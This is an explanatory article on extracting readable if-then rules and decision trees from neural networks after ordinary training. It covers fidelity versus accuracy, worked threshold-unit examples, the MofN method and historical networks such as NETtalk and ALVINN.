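# Extracting rules from neural networks after ordinary training

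## What it means to extract rules from a trained network

Rule extraction translates what a trained neural network has learned into statements that people can read, usually if-then rules or a decision tree. A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, which are set from examples during training. The trained network may be very good at diagnosing a disease or recognising a spoken word, but a doctor or an engineer can learn almost nothing from a list of its weights about how the inputs lead to the output. *Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks* (Craven, 1996) defines the task as taking a trained network and its training data and producing a description that is "comprehensible yet closely approximates the network's predictive behavior".

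A hospital may want such a description to check the basis of a diagnosis before relying on it, and a scientist may want one in the hope that the network has learned a pattern nobody had noticed. Fitting a readable model directly to the data would be simpler, but Craven argued that networks predict better than readable models on some problems. That argument applies only to those problems.

### How a network computes and learns

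A feed-forward network consists of units arranged in layers. Each unit holds one number, its activation. The activations in the input layer represent the facts of a case, such as a patient's age, or 1 for a smoker and 0 for a non-smoker. Numbers pass in one direction, from the input layer through one or more layers of hidden units to the output layer. A decision procedure then turns the output activations into an answer, for instance "disease" if the output exceeds 0.5.

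Every hidden and output unit carries out the same small calculation. It multiplies each incoming activation by the weight on that connection, sums the products and adds a constant of its own, the bias:

net = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + bias

A squashing function converts this sum into the unit's activation. A common choice is the logistic function, 1/(1 + e^(−net)), which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. With incoming activations 1, 0 and 1, weights 2, −1 and 0.5, and a bias of −1, the sum is 1.5 and the activation is about 0.82. Without the squashing function, a stack of layers would reduce to a single weighted sum, so the hidden units would not extend what the network can compute.

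The weights come from training. The standard method is backpropagation, which Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams described in *Learning representations by back-propagating errors* (1986). It starts from small random weights and runs each training example forward through the layers. It then measures the error, E, as half the sum of the squared differences between the actual and the desired outputs. A backward pass works out how much E would change if each weight changed slightly. For a weight into an output unit this follows directly from the output error, the slope of the squashing function and the activation arriving through that weight. For a hidden unit, the method adds up the effects on all the units that it feeds, each multiplied by the connecting weight, and so works back layer by layer. Each weight then moves a small step in the direction that lowers E:

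Δw = −ε ∂E/∂w

where ε sets the size of the step. The whole cycle repeats, often thousands of times.

E does not depend on whether a person can read the result. From here on, "ordinary training" means fitting the weights only to do the task well, without choosing a loss term, architecture or starting weights to make rules easier to extract. "Special training" means choosing any of these for that purpose.

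### Why the weights are hard to read

One obstacle is the number of parameters. A modest network with 100 inputs, 20 hidden units and one output has 2,020 weights and 21 biases, and large modern networks have billions of parameters. But a small network can also be hard to understand, because the effect of one input may depend on the values of the others.

Rumelhart and colleagues trained a network with six yes-or-no inputs and two hidden units to detect whether the input pattern was symmetrical about its middle. No single input is evidence for or against symmetry, so the network can't detect it by adding up evidence from each input separately. After 1,425 sweeps through the 64 possible patterns, the weights into each hidden unit from mirror-image positions were equal in size and opposite in sign. The weighted inputs from a symmetrical pattern therefore cancel to zero, and both hidden units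 stay off because their biases are negative. The output unit has a positive bias, so it comes on. Any asymmetry leaves a remainder that switches on one hidden unit, which suppresses the output. A patient reader can work this out from the diagram, but only by considering all the weights together, because the weight on any one input has no meaning that can be stated on its own.

Another question is what the hidden units stand for. The easiest scheme to understand uses one unit for each thing represented, which *Distributed Representations* (Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart, 1986) calls a local representation. Training seldom produces this scheme. Touretzky and Hinton define a distributed representation as one in which activity in many units represents each symbol, and each unit helps represent many symbols. A second network of Rumelhart and colleagues learned the relationships in two family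 trees, one English and one Italian, with 24 people in total. Its first hidden layer had only six units for encoding a person. One unit mainly encoded nationality, another generation, and another the branch of the family, and no unit stood for an individual.

This was a favourable case, since a person can still identify what several of the units represent. The experimenters also shrank every weight by 0.2 percent after each change to make the weights easier to interpret, which is already a small departure from ordinary training. Craven pointed out that in larger networks, the features that hidden units encode may not match anything familiar in the problem.

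### Rules, trees and how to judge them

A rule is a statement that the network gives a certain output whenever its input meets a certain condition. *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks* (Wurm, 2025) writes this as φ(x) ⇒ ψ(N(x)), where x is the input, N(x) the network's output, φ the condition and ψ the conclusion. The rule must hold for every x, so one counterexample refutes it.

A conjunctive rule joins its conditions with "and", as in "if the patient smokes *and* is over 60, then the output is 'disease'". An m-of-n rule applies when at least m of its n conditions are true. For example, a rule with the condition "at least 2 of {smoker, over 60, high blood pressure}" is equivalent to three conjunctive rules, one for each pair. A decision tree arranges the conditions as a sequence of tests. In Craven's invented example for heart disease, the first test checks the result of a resting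 electrocardiogram, and a later one checks whether cholesterol exceeds 200. Each case follows the branches that match its values until it reaches a leaf, marked "disease" or "okay". Every path from the top of the tree to a leaf can be written as a conjunctive rule.

Fidelity is the share of cases in which the extracted rules give the same output as the network. Accuracy is the share of cases in which a model gives the correct output. For a given set of rules, either measure can be higher than the other. Suppose a network gives a yes-or-no diagnosis for 100 patients and gets 80 of them right.

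| | Same output as the network | Correct diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Network | 100 | 80 |
| Rule set A | 95 | 77 |
| Rule set B | 86 | 88 |

Rule set A differs from the network on five patients. The network diagnosed four of them correctly and one incorrectly, so A's accuracy is 80 − 4 + 1 = 77 percent. Rule set B differs on fourteen patients, of whom the network diagnosed three correctly and eleven incorrectly, so B's accuracy is 80 − 3 + 11 = 88 percent. B is more accurate, but A is the better choice for auditing the network because it describes the network's behavior more closely.

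The gap also appears in real data. In *Faithful to What?*, Eshbaugh (2025) trained a network to predict medical insurance costs, then fitted a linear model to the network's outputs. The linear model matched those outputs with an R² of 0.92, where 1 means a perfect match and 0 means no improvement on always guessing the average. On the actual costs, the network scored 0.87, a linear model fitted directly to the costs scored 0.78, and the linear model fitted to the network's outputs scored only 0.67. This is one network on one dataset, but it shows that high fidelity does not guarantee good predictions.

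Papers use "accuracy" and "fidelity" inconsistently, so it helps to check which quantity a paper reports. Kodavanti, Shahrzad and Miikkulainen (2026), in *NeuroRule*, evolve rule sets to match a network and call the share of matching outputs "accuracy", though it is fidelity under the definitions above. Wurm notes the reverse, that the literature often uses "fidelity" for agreement with the training data.

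Comprehensibility, or how easily a person can inspect and understand the description, is harder to measure, so researchers mostly count something instead. Kodavanti and colleagues count the conditions across all the rules and treat a lower total as more readable. *From Abductive Explanations to Global Logical Rules for Node Classification in SGCs* (2026) compares two extraction methods on networks that classify the nodes of a graph, and reports both the number of rules and the fidelity. On Cora, a standard dataset of scientific papers linked by citations, one method reached 90.7 percent fidelity with 77 rules and the other 78.6 percent with 318, so a shorter description can be more faithful. But these counts don't show whether a person can keep 77 rules in mind, or whether the conditions mean anything to an expert in the field.

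Craven also asked that an extraction method scale to networks with many inputs and units, and that it be general. A general method applies to a wide class of networks and does not require a special training procedure or a restricted architecture. Extraction after ordinary training depends on this generality.

### A network small enough to solve by hand

Craven illustrated the task with a network that has five yes-or-no inputs and a single output unit, with no hidden layer. The weights on x₁ to x₅ are 6, 4, 4, 0 and −4, and the bias is −9. In place of a smooth squashing function the output unit has a threshold: it gives 1 when the sum exceeds 0, and otherwise 0. So the output is 1 exactly when

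6x₁ + 4x₂ + 4x₃ + 0x₄ − 4x₅ − 9 > 0

Take x₁ first. If it is 0, the most that the other inputs can supply is 4 + 4 = 8, which falls short of the 9 needed. Every rule for output 1 must therefore include x₁. If x₁ is 1, it supplies 6 of the 9, and the remaining inputs must bring in more than 3. They come in steps of 4, so the requirement is x₂ + x₃ − x₅ ≥ 1. Adding 1 to both sides gives x₂ + x₃ + (1 − x₅) ≥ 2, which is to say that at least two of the conditions "x₂ is true", "x₃ is true" and "x₅ is false" must hold. Writing out the pairs gives three rules for output 1:

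- if x₁ and x₂ and x₃
- if x₁ and x₂ and not x₅
- if x₁ and x₃ and not x₅

A rule is valid if the sum stays above 0 even when the inputs it doesn't name take their least favourable values. Under the second rule, the named inputs give 6 + 4 + 0 − 9 = 1. The free inputs, x₃ and x₄, can add between 0 and 4 (the thesis prints 6 as the upper limit, but the weights are 4 and 0), so the sum lies between 1 and 5. The third rule works the same way with x₂ and x₃ swapped. Under the first rule, the named inputs give 6 + 4 + 4 − 9 = 5, and x₅ can subtract at most 4, so the range is again 1 to 5.

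The three rules are as general as they can be, because removing any condition would allow the sum to be negative. For example, removing "not x₅" from the second rule allows x₅ to be true while x₃ is false, which gives 6 + 4 − 4 − 9 = −3. In each rule, the sum can fall to −5 without x₁ and to −3 without either of the other two conditions. The rules cover 8 of the 32 possible inputs, and the output is 0 for the other 24. They can be written more briefly as a single m-of-n expression, x₁ and at least 2 of {x₂, x₃, not x₅}.

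This description has a fidelity of 100 percent. Craven observed that a finite set of rules can exactly describe any network with discrete inputs and discrete output classes, because there are only finitely many inputs. *Łukasiewicz Neural Networks Extended* (2026), which proposes networks built so that their weights can be read exactly as logical formulas, attributes an "irreducible fidelity gap" to rules extracted after training, but this goes too far as a statement of principle.

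The main difficulty is that an exact set of rules can be very long. The symmetry network also has an exact description, but flipping any one input of a symmetrical pattern destroys the symmetry, so every valid conjunctive rule for "symmetrical" must include all six inputs. Covering the eight symmetrical patterns therefore takes eight rules of six conditions each, even though the concept is simple. In *Extracting Rules from Artificial Neural Networks with Distributed Representations*, Thrun doubted that techniques would ever exist for turning arbitrary networks into rule sets that are both compact and accurate.

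### Why the search grows, and two ways to conduct it

Deriving rules by hand is impractical for networks with many more than five inputs. In a conjunctive rule, each yes-or-no input can appear as true, appear as false, or be absent, so n inputs allow 3ⁿ possible rules. That is 243 for five inputs, about 3.5 billion for twenty, and roughly 3.4 × 10³⁰ for the 64 pixels of an eight-by-eight black-and-white image. Limiting rules to at most three conditions reduces the candidates for twenty inputs to 9,921, but the search then misses any rule that needs a fourth condition.

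Checking a single candidate rule can also be hard. For a single threshold unit it takes one sum, as above, but networks with hidden layers may have no such shortcut. Wurm proved that deciding whether a rule holds is co-NP-complete for networks of ReLU units, a widely used type that passes on positive sums unchanged and turns negative ones into 0, so no known method is fast in every case. The proof builds a network whose output reaches 1 only if some assignment of true and false satisfies a given logical formula. Confirming the rule "the output always stays below 1" then amounts to proving that the formula has no solution, a notoriously hard problem. This is a worst-case result, and checking a rule for a particular trained network may be much easier.

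Extraction methods differ in how they treat the hidden layers. A unit-by-unit method, also called local or decompositional, treats each hidden and output unit as a small network, writes rules for it and then joins the rules. If hidden unit h₁ comes on when x₁ and x₂ are true, h₂ when x₅ is true, and the output when either h₁ or h₂ is on, substitution gives "x₁ and x₂, or x₅". The search is smaller because, with activations between 0 and 1, the sign of each weight determines whether an input can help turn the unit on only when true or only when false. That leaves 2ⁿ candidates per unit instead of 3ⁿ, or 32 instead of 243 for five inputs. However, the method assumes that every unit is close to fully on or fully off, which ordinary training does not ensure. A whole-network method, also called global, relates the inputs directly to the outputs and does not need rules for the hidden units. Examples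 are Thrun's validity interval analysis, which tests a rule by working out what ranges of activation are possible throughout the network, and Craven's program Trepan, which grows a decision tree from the network's outputs on chosen inputs. Methods like Trepan, which only query the network, are also called pedagogical, and *Bern2Edge* (2026) still divides the field into pedagogical and decompositional methods. Whole-network methods can work on networks as ordinary training leaves them, but they cannot use the signs of the weights in this way and face all 3ⁿ candidates unless they find another way to narrow the search.

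## Successful networks that were never trained to be readable

Whole-network methods give up the shortcuts available when analyzing one unit at a time. Thrun justified this by citing neural networks that researchers had applied to speech, vision and robotics, handwritten characters, medical diagnosis and game playing by the early 1990s. The designers wanted results such as correct pronunciations or safe steering, and extracting rules had, in Thrun's words, "barely played a role".

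Most of the extraction methods that Thrun reviewed worked unit by unit. This is easiest when a unit has few incoming connections, has an activation close to 0 or 1, and stands for something a person can name. The networks lacked these properties to very different degrees.

### Pronouncing English text

NETtalk, which Sejnowski and Rosenberg described in *Parallel Networks that Learn to Pronounce English Text* (1987), converts written English into phonemes, the elementary sounds of speech. English spelling has rules and exceptions. For example, the "a" is long in "brave" and "gave" but not in "have". Commercial speech synthesisers of the time, such as DECtalk, used hand-written phonological rules, plus a look-up table of about a million bits for common and irregular words. NETtalk had to learn both the rules and the exceptions from examples.

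The network receives seven letters at a time and gives the phoneme for the middle one. Each of the seven positions has 29 input units, 26 for letters and three for punctuation and word boundaries, and exactly one of the 29 is on. All 203 input units feed 80 hidden units, which feed 26 output units. Twenty-one of the outputs represent features of articulation; "p", for example, is coded as unvoiced, labial and a stop. The other five represent stress and syllable boundaries. A final step compares the output pattern with the code for every phoneme and picks the closest. The network has 18,320 connections and a threshold for each of its 309 units, for a total of 18,629 parameters.

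Training started from small random weights and used backpropagation to lower the squared error. On the 1,000 most common words of a pocket dictionary, a version with 120 hidden units got 98 percent of phonemes right, while a version with no hidden units levelled off at 82 percent. Without further training, the 120-unit network got 77 percent right on the full dictionary of 20,012 words. After five training passes through that dictionary, it got 90 percent right.

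Sejnowski and Rosenberg also examined the hidden layer of the 80-unit version. For any input, about 20 percent of the hidden units were highly active, and most of the others were barely active or inactive. The activations were therefore close to on-off, although nothing in the training required this. What the units meant was much less clear, because although one responded only to vowels, most took part in more than one regularity. The knowledge was also spread out. Randomly changing every weight by up to 0.5 had little effect on performance, even though the average size of a weight was only 0.8.

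Sejnowski and Rosenberg trained three networks from different random starting weights. The trained weights were completely different, and no unit in one network had an identifiable counterpart in another. But when they grouped the letter-to-sound pairs by the hidden activity each pair produced, all three networks gave nearly the same hierarchy, with vowels and consonants completely separate. Rules for individual units would therefore change from one training run to the next, even though the networks had learned much the same thing. This is a good reason to describe the whole network instead.

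### Recognising consonants

In *Phoneme Recognition Using Time-Delay Neural Networks*, Waibel, Hanazawa and colleagues (1989) trained networks to tell apart "b", "d" and "g" in spoken Japanese. The input is 150 milliseconds of sound, divided into 15 frames, with 16 numbers per frame giving the energy in different frequency bands. Each of the eight units in the first hidden layer takes input from three successive frames, or 48 numbers, and applies the same weights at each of the 13 possible positions along the recording. Three units in a second hidden layer do the same with windows of five frames, and each output unit sums the evidence from one of them over time. Sharing weights lets the network detect a sound wherever it occurs in the recording and keeps the network small, with about 520 adjustable numbers.

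Waibel and colleagues trained a separate network for each of three professional announcers. Training minimised the mean squared error on roughly 800 examples over 20,000 to 50,000 iterations. The networks correctly identified 98.5 percent of 1,946 test consonants. The laboratory's best hidden Markov model, a statistical model of sequences and then the leading technique in speech recognition, scored 93.7 percent. However, the two systems received the sound in different formats, so the gap may not be due entirely to the network.

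Several hidden units in this network detected features that a phonetician would recognise. One responded to a second formant (formants are resonances of the vocal tract) that started at around 1,600 Hz and then fell or rose. Another responded to a steady second formant from about 1,800 Hz. A third stayed on except at the onset of the vowel. Training produced these detectors only because they helped with the task. But a unit with a clear meaning doesn't guarantee a simple rule. The "d" in "da" activates the steady-formant unit, while the "d" in "do" activates the moving-formant unit, so any rule for "d" has to include alternatives as well as timing.

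The speech recognition paper that Thrun cited was a follow-up, Waibel's *Modular Construction of Time-Delay Neural Networks for Speech Recognition* (1989). Waibel trained one network to recognise "b", "d" and "g" and another to recognise "p", "t" and "k", and each was more than 98 percent accurate. Taking the strongest output from the two gave only 60.5 percent on all six consonants, because each network had been trained on only three of them. Any rules extracted from either network would have had the same limitation. A larger network trained on all six reached 98.3 percent, but training it took 18 days and several restarts, compared with three days for the "b", "d" and "g" network. Waibel got 98.6 percent by keeping the hidden layers of the small networks, adding four new units and then adjusting all the weights together. Similar methods produced networks that recognised all the Japanese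 consonants with 96 percent accuracy.

### Steering a van

ALVINN steered a modified Chevy van that Carnegie Mellon University used to test autonomous driving. Pomerleau's *ALVINN* describes the input as a 30-by-32 video image, an 8-by-32 image from a laser range finder, and one unit indicating whether the road was lighter or darker than its surroundings in the previous image. Each of the 1,217 input units connects to all 29 hidden units, and each hidden unit connects to all 46 output units. One output represents the relative brightness of the road. The other 45 correspond to steering directions from sharp left to sharp right, and the van follows the most active one.

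The training targets for the steering units formed a "hill" of activation, with 1.00 for the correct direction and 0.89, 0.61, 0.32 and 0.10 for successive units on either side. The task therefore required graded activations, not the on-off values that suit unit-by-unit extraction.

Pomerleau trained the network on 1,200 simulated images, since collecting real ones for every kind of road and light would have been difficult. After 40 passes, its choice was within two units of the correct direction on about 90 percent of new simulated images. It also drove the van along a 400-metre path through woods, in sunny weather, at half a metre per second. A conventional image-processing program had recently driven the same course about as accurately at twice the speed, on a faster computer. ALVINN had only matched that program's accuracy, although Thrun wrote that neural networks had frequently outperformed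 traditional approaches. ALVINN's advantage was that training took half an hour, while the conventional program had taken months of work.

When all the training roads had the same width, a typical hidden unit responded to roads in several positions. Pomerleau's example responded both to a road slightly to the left and to one in the middle or slightly to the right, and it supported two different turns. When the widths varied, a typical unit detected a single edge of the road. The architecture was the same in both cases, so what a hidden unit detected depended on the training images.

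The speech and driving networks compare as follows. The NETtalk column describes the 80-unit version.

| | NETtalk | Time-delay network | ALVINN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connections into each first-layer hidden unit | 203 | 48 | 1,217 |
| Weights and biases | 18,629 | about 520 | about 36,700 |
| Typical hidden unit | several spelling patterns | often one acoustic event | one to three roads, or one edge |
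| Result | 95% of phonemes in 1,000 training words | 98.5% of test consonants | about 90% of new simulated images within two units |

Waibel's lecture *ALVINN* describes a later, smaller version of the network with 960 inputs, 4 hidden units (down from 29) and 30 outputs, with 3,994 weights in total. Each hidden unit still had 960 incoming connections from the image.

### Reading zip codes

In *Backpropagation Applied to Handwritten Zip Code Recognition* (1989), LeCun, Boser and colleagues used a single network to go from a standard-size image of a digit from a handwritten US zip code to the final choice of digit. The US Postal Service supplied 9,298 scans from mail that passed through Buffalo, New York, according to Guinness World Records' *First neural network to identify handwritten characters*, and the researchers used 7,291 of them for training. According to Karpathy's *Deep Neural Nets*,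 the images were 16 by 16 pixels and the network had about 1,000 units. A companion paper, *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Back-Propagation Network* (1989), reports a 1 percent error rate on zip code digits, with the system rejecting about 9 percent of them.

LeCun and colleagues heavily constrained this network's architecture to leave as few free parameters as possible without reducing its computing power too much. They expected a network with built-in knowledge of the task to do better on new images. The training still counts as ordinary because the constraints were meant to improve recognition, not to help extract rules. Having fewer connections may help a rule extractor, but the inputs are still pixels, and one pixel means little by itself.

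### Pap tests and backgammon

Thrun's example from medical diagnosis was a system for Pap tests, in which a laboratory examines cells from the cervix for signs of cancer. He cited J. Rennie's *Cancer Catcher*, a May 1990 *Scientific American* article about a network that catches errors that "slip through" these tests. A magazine article is weaker evidence of success than the comparison that Waibel and colleagues ran on test data. But the example shows why people wanted explanations, since a doctor needs to know what in the slide triggered the flag when a network flags one that a laboratory has passed as normal.

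For game playing, Thrun cited Gerald Tesauro's *Practical Issues in Temporal Difference Learning* (1992). Tesauro's network takes a backgammon position as input and estimates how the game will end. It learned by playing against itself. After each move, training shifted its estimate for the earlier position towards its estimate for the later one, and at the end of the game towards the actual result, so nobody had to label positions as good or bad. With no knowledge of strategy built in, the network reached a strong intermediate level and played better than the commercial programs of the time.

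### Why not require networks to be readable?

Thrun gave two reasons against requiring networks to have sparse, on-off, meaningful units so that rules can be extracted from them. The requirement would exclude most existing networks, and it would discourage distributed representations, which researchers often credit for networks' ability to generalise to new cases.

The first reply is stronger when a replacement is harder to train. Waibel's six-consonant network took 18 days to train, so retraining it for readability would have been a serious burden. ALVINN took half an hour, and Pomerleau could generate as many simulated roads as he liked. Retraining a network like that is reasonable, at least if the replacement drives as well. The reply is also weak for someone who hasn't trained a network yet.

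The reply about generalisation depends on a claim that Thrun reported but did not test. NETtalk's rise from 82 to 98 percent shows that a hidden layer helped on the training words, but not that the layer had to be distributed, because Sejnowski and Rosenberg did not compare it with an equally large layer of units that each had one meaning. The time-delay network generalised very well even though several of its units were easy to interpret. So some features can be both useful and readable, but it is still unknown how much accuracy a network would lose if all of them had to be readable.

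Craven also wanted methods that work without special training, and his reasons for using networks support this. Infinitely many models can fit the same training examples, so every learning method must favor some over others, a tendency Craven calls its inductive bias. This bias consists of the range of models the method can represent and its order of preference among them. For example, a network with no hidden layer can only represent classes that a weighted sum can separate, and most methods try simple models before complicated ones. No bias is best for every problem. Extracting rules from a network is worthwhile only where the network's bias suits the problem better than a readable model's.

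Craven gave examples of problems that suit neural networks better than readable models. In Q-learning, an agent learns by trial and error how good each action is in each situation. The method needs a model that gives continuous values and can change after every example, and few readable models can do both. Recurrent networks, which carry information from one time step to the next, suit predictions about sequences. On other problems, networks predict better, and Craven cited several studies from 1989 to 1991 that found this.

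Training a network to be readable changes its inductive bias. A penalty that pushes activations towards 0 or 1 changes which weights training tends to produce, and a limit on connections changes what the network can represent. Even if the extracted rules match the new network perfectly, they describe a different learner from the one that did best on the problem. If the original network stays in use, the rules don't explain its decisions.

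A specially trained network therefore needs a fresh evaluation, but it will not necessarily perform worse. LeCun and colleagues deliberately changed their network's bias by restricting its architecture, because they expected this to improve generalisation. A restriction chosen for readability could also help if the task has a simple structure. Advocates of readable models go further and argue that readability often involves no loss of accuracy.

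### What people would do with the rules

Craven listed five uses for a readable model, and the networks above provide a case for each.

The first use is validation, such as checking the basis of a medical diagnosis. A pathologist might want to confirm that the Pap-test network reacts to the cells and not to how the laboratory prepared the slide. Validation needs high fidelity, because a rule set that differs from the network in a few cases may hide the fault the pathologist is looking for.

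Another use is to discover relationships that the network has learned from the data but that nobody had recognised as important. The time-delay network learned to detect formant movements, which phoneticians already knew about, but in a less studied field the same kind of finding could be new. Fidelity matters less for this use, since scientists can test a suggested relationship directly against data.

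An explanation covers a single decision, so it doesn't require a description of the whole network. At a fork in the road, ALVINN's output could favor two widely separated directions, one for each branch, and the steering often swung between them. An engineer who wanted to know why the van swerved would only need an account of what the network did at that moment.

Understanding a model can also help people choose better input features and improve accuracy. Pomerleau found that ALVINN drove no worse when he replaced the range finder's readings with a constant "no obstacles" image. Extracted rules that rarely used the range finder would have suggested the same thing. In NETtalk, widening the window from seven letters to eleven raised accuracy from 95 to 97.5 percent after 55 passes through the training words. Rules that often depended on the outermost letters would have been a reason to try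 a wider window.

The remaining use is refining a set of rules that is already roughly right. The network learns corrections from examples, and someone then has to translate the corrections back into rules. For instance, engineers could try to improve the hand-written pronunciation rules of a system like DECtalk by training a network on a dictionary. But researchers who refine rules often set a network's starting weights from the old rules, which is not possible for a network that is already trained.

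### The arguments don't show that short rules exist

Thrun and Craven gave good reasons to want a method that works on ordinary networks, but these networks may not have descriptions that are both short and faithful. Thrun accepted this and wrote that neural networks "are their own best description".

NETtalk gives some grounds for hope. Sejnowski and Rosenberg estimated that each weight needs only about 4 bits of precision, so the whole network takes about 80,000 bits to store. The dictionary, with its stress marks, takes nearly 2,000,000. The network is far too small to have memorised the dictionary, so it must have relied on regularities in English spelling. At least some of these are simple. For example, the network eventually pronounced every soft "c" in its training words correctly, and a few lines of text can state when "c" is soft. However, nobody can read NETtalk's weights as they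 would read text, even though 80,000 bits is equivalent to only 10,000 characters of plain text, or a few printed pages.

Thrun did not extract rules from any of the large systems he cited. His 1993 University of Bonn report, *Extracting Provably Correct Rules from Artificial Neural Networks*, includes results on the MONK's problems, a set of small, deliberately simple artificial tasks for comparing learning methods. For these, his method recovered compact rules from weights already published in the original 1991 report, of which he was the lead author. His main example in the later paper was a network with five hidden units that models the position of a robot arm. About 11 rules covered half of the arm's possible configurations, but 10,000 rules covered only 84.4 percent. The uncovered cases lay mostly near the boundary between safe and unsafe positions. Because that boundary is curved,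 no finite number of his rules could cover every case.

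## Reading rules off individual units, and the training this requires

Thrun looked for rules that describe the robot-arm network as a whole. Unit-by-unit methods avoid such a large search by finding rules for one hidden or output unit at a time and then combining them. The combined rules are faithful to the network only if its units behave in ways that ordinary training doesn't ensure, so many inventors of these methods also changed the training.

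### What the units have to be like

Most unit-by-unit methods assume that every unit's activation is close to 1 (on) or 0 (off). Each connection then carries either its full weight or nothing, so the weights alone determine when a unit turns on. Towell and Shavlik (1993), in *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks*, also assume that training doesn't much change what a unit stands for, which lets a person name each unit's rule.

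The first assumption can fail. Suppose two hidden units each have an activation of 0.4 and feed an output unit through weights of 3, and the output unit has a bias of −2. The sum is 1.2 + 1.2 − 2 = 0.4, so the output unit is more on than off. Rounding both activations down to 0 changes the sum to −2, which would turn the output off.

Towell and Shavlik did not think this assumption very restrictive, because a steeper squashing function, 1/(1 + e^(−s·net)) with s at 5 or more, is close to a step. A sum of 1.5 gives an activation of 0.82 when s is 1 and 0.999 when s is 5. But a sum of 0.2 gives only 0.73 even when s is 5, and steepening the function in a finished network changes every activation downstream. Someone who wants steep units without altering a finished network has to choose them before training, as Fu did in a 1991 method.

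### How the weights narrow the search

The signs of the weights cut the number of candidate rules for a unit from 3ⁿ to 2ⁿ, because each input can appear in only one form, either plain or negated. With twenty inputs, this leaves 1,048,576 candidates instead of about 3.5 billion. If rules are limited to three conditions, it leaves 1,351 instead of 9,921.

The sizes of the weights also narrow the search. If the input with the largest weight can't turn the unit on by itself, no other single input can, so the search can skip the rest. Sethi and Yoo showed in 1994 that a search ordered this way visits on the order of √(2n/π) · 2ⁿ/n candidates. This is roughly the number of ways to choose half of the inputs, or about 185,000 for twenty inputs. The growth is still exponential. A first-layer hidden unit in NETtalk has 203 inputs, and 2²⁰³ is about 10⁶¹.

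Towell and Shavlik call the direct approach the subset method. Their version first searches for sets of positive weights that are together large enough to turn the unit on. For each set, it then searches for sets of negative weights that would turn the unit off again, and it writes a rule that requires the positive inputs and excludes the negative combinations. They capped the number of sets at each stage and still got about 300 rules for each of the two DNA problems described below.

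Simple patterns were also hard to see in those lists. In one of Towell and Shavlik's examples, inputs B, C and D have equal positive weights and E has a negative weight of the same size. The subset method gives four rules of three conditions each, which together are equivalent to "at least 3 of {B, C, D, not E}". Towell and Shavlik built their own method, MofN, to look for rules of this form directly.

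### MofN in six steps

MofN treats connections with similar weights as interchangeable, so it only has to count how many inputs in a group are true. Craven illustrated it with one output unit and five yes-or-no inputs, with weights of 7.1, 7.1, 2.5, 2.5 and 2.5 and a bias of −4.5. Those weights are already averages, so to show the grouping and averaging steps as well, suppose that training had produced 7.2, 7.0, 2.6, 2.5 and 2.4.

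1. **Cluster.** Put each weight in a group of its own and keep merging the two closest groups until no two are closer than 0.25. This gives {7.2, 7.0} and {2.6, 2.5, 2.4}.
2. **Average.** Replace each weight by the mean of its group, which gives Craven's 7.1 and 2.5.
3. **Eliminate.** Drop any group that can never change whether the unit is on. Then run the training examples through the network and drop any group whose removal never makes a difference to the unit. In the example, the smaller weights decide the matter whenever x₁ and x₂ are both false, so both groups stay.
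4. **Optimise.** Freeze the weights and retrain the biases by backpropagation, with a steep squashing function, to repair the damage from the earlier steps. In the example, leave the bias at −4.5.
5. **Extract.** Write the unit as a weighted count. It is on if 7.1 × (number true among x₁, x₂) + 2.5 × (number true among x₃, x₄, x₅) exceeds 4.5.
6. **Simplify.** Remove the weights where possible. One large weight is enough, since 7.1 > 4.5. Two small ones are enough, since 5.0 > 4.5, but one is not. The rules are "at least 1 of {x₁, x₂}" and "at least 2 of {x₃, x₄, x₅}". Conjunctive rules for the same unit would number five.

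The third step does much of the simplifying in a larger network. Towell and Shavlik give an example with three connections of weight 6.1 and four of weight 1.1. Suppose the unit needs a total of, say, 11 to turn on. Two large weights are enough by themselves (12.2), while one large weight falls short even with all four small ones added (10.5). The small weights therefore never affect the result and can be removed, which leaves the rule "at least 2 of 3".

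The last step doesn't always produce a single rule. A unit that comes on when 5.1 × (number true among B, C, D, E) + 3.5 × (number true among X, Y, Z) exceeds 10 needs three rules, because it comes on if two of the first group are true, if one of the first and two of the second are true, or if all three of the second are true. When a unit would need more than five rules, MofN leaves the weighted count as it is. But the method is fast, with a running time that grows roughly with the cube of the number of connections into a unit, whereas the subset method's grows exponentially.

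Step 4 alters weights after training, but only in a copy of the network. The original can stay in use, and a fidelity test measures how much the copy differs from it.

### Starting weights taken from rules

Averaging weights does little harm when they already fall into a few groups. Towell and Shavlik produced such groups by choosing the starting weights. Their program KBANN takes rules that experts believe to be roughly right and builds a network from them, with units for the rules' conclusions. According to Craven, connections that correspond to conditions in the rules start at about 4 or −4, all others start near 0, and the weights remain fairly well clustered after training. The hidden units have names from the start, so the extracted rules can use those names.

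One test was to recognize promoters, short stretches of DNA where gene expression begins. The network had four input units for each of 57 positions in the sequence. The initial rules came from the biological literature and were so strict that they rejected all 106 examples, half of which were promoters. The MofN rules extracted after training were about as accurate on new sequences as the network. They were significantly more accurate than the subset rules and than rules from three methods that use no network.

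The other test concerned splice junctions, the points where a cell cuts superfluous DNA out of a gene. MofN again matched the network's accuracy, but so did C4.5, a widely used program that learns decision trees and rules directly from data. Accuracy therefore did not justify the work of extracting rules from the network on this problem.

MofN extracted nine rules from the promoter network, which had about 3,000 connections. The subset method produced 322 rules with 1,582 conditions, and these performed worse. Towell and Shavlik called their nine rules "somewhat murky" because several contained weighted counts. The rules were still of interest to biologists because they showed that the trained network no longer used the initial rules about the twist of the DNA helix. This suggests that the twist matters less than the theory behind those rules implied.

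On the training examples, the MofN rules matched the network's answers in 99 percent of promoter cases and 93 percent of splice-junction cases. But when the network was wrong, they matched it in only 10 percent of promoter cases and 31 percent of splice-junction cases, so someone who reads the rules to find the network's mistakes would miss most of them.

Extraction simplifies the network. Towell (1991), in *Symbolic Knowledge and Neural Networks*, found that extracted rules often classified new examples better than the network they came from. Towell and Shavlik's explanation is that the network had used many small weights to fit chance patterns in the training data, and MofN removed those weights. When they changed the training to reduce overfitting, the rules lost their advantage on the promoter-recognition task.

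Starting from rules can also prevent a network from learning when the rules are wrong. Towell and Shavlik deliberately corrupted the correct theory for the second MONK's problem, in which the answer is "yes" if exactly two of six conditions hold. Under 7 of 15 corruptions, the knowledge-based network could not learn even its training examples. An ordinary network with random starting weights learned the problem reliably from 47 percent of the cases. Whenever the knowledge-based network did learn the problem, MofN recovered the correct rule.

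Towell and Shavlik listed MofN's need for a knowledge-based network as a limitation and called extraction from arbitrary networks "extremely difficult". Craven cites Towell's 1991 report that MofN did not find small sets of accurate rules in conventional networks.

### Other ways to change the training

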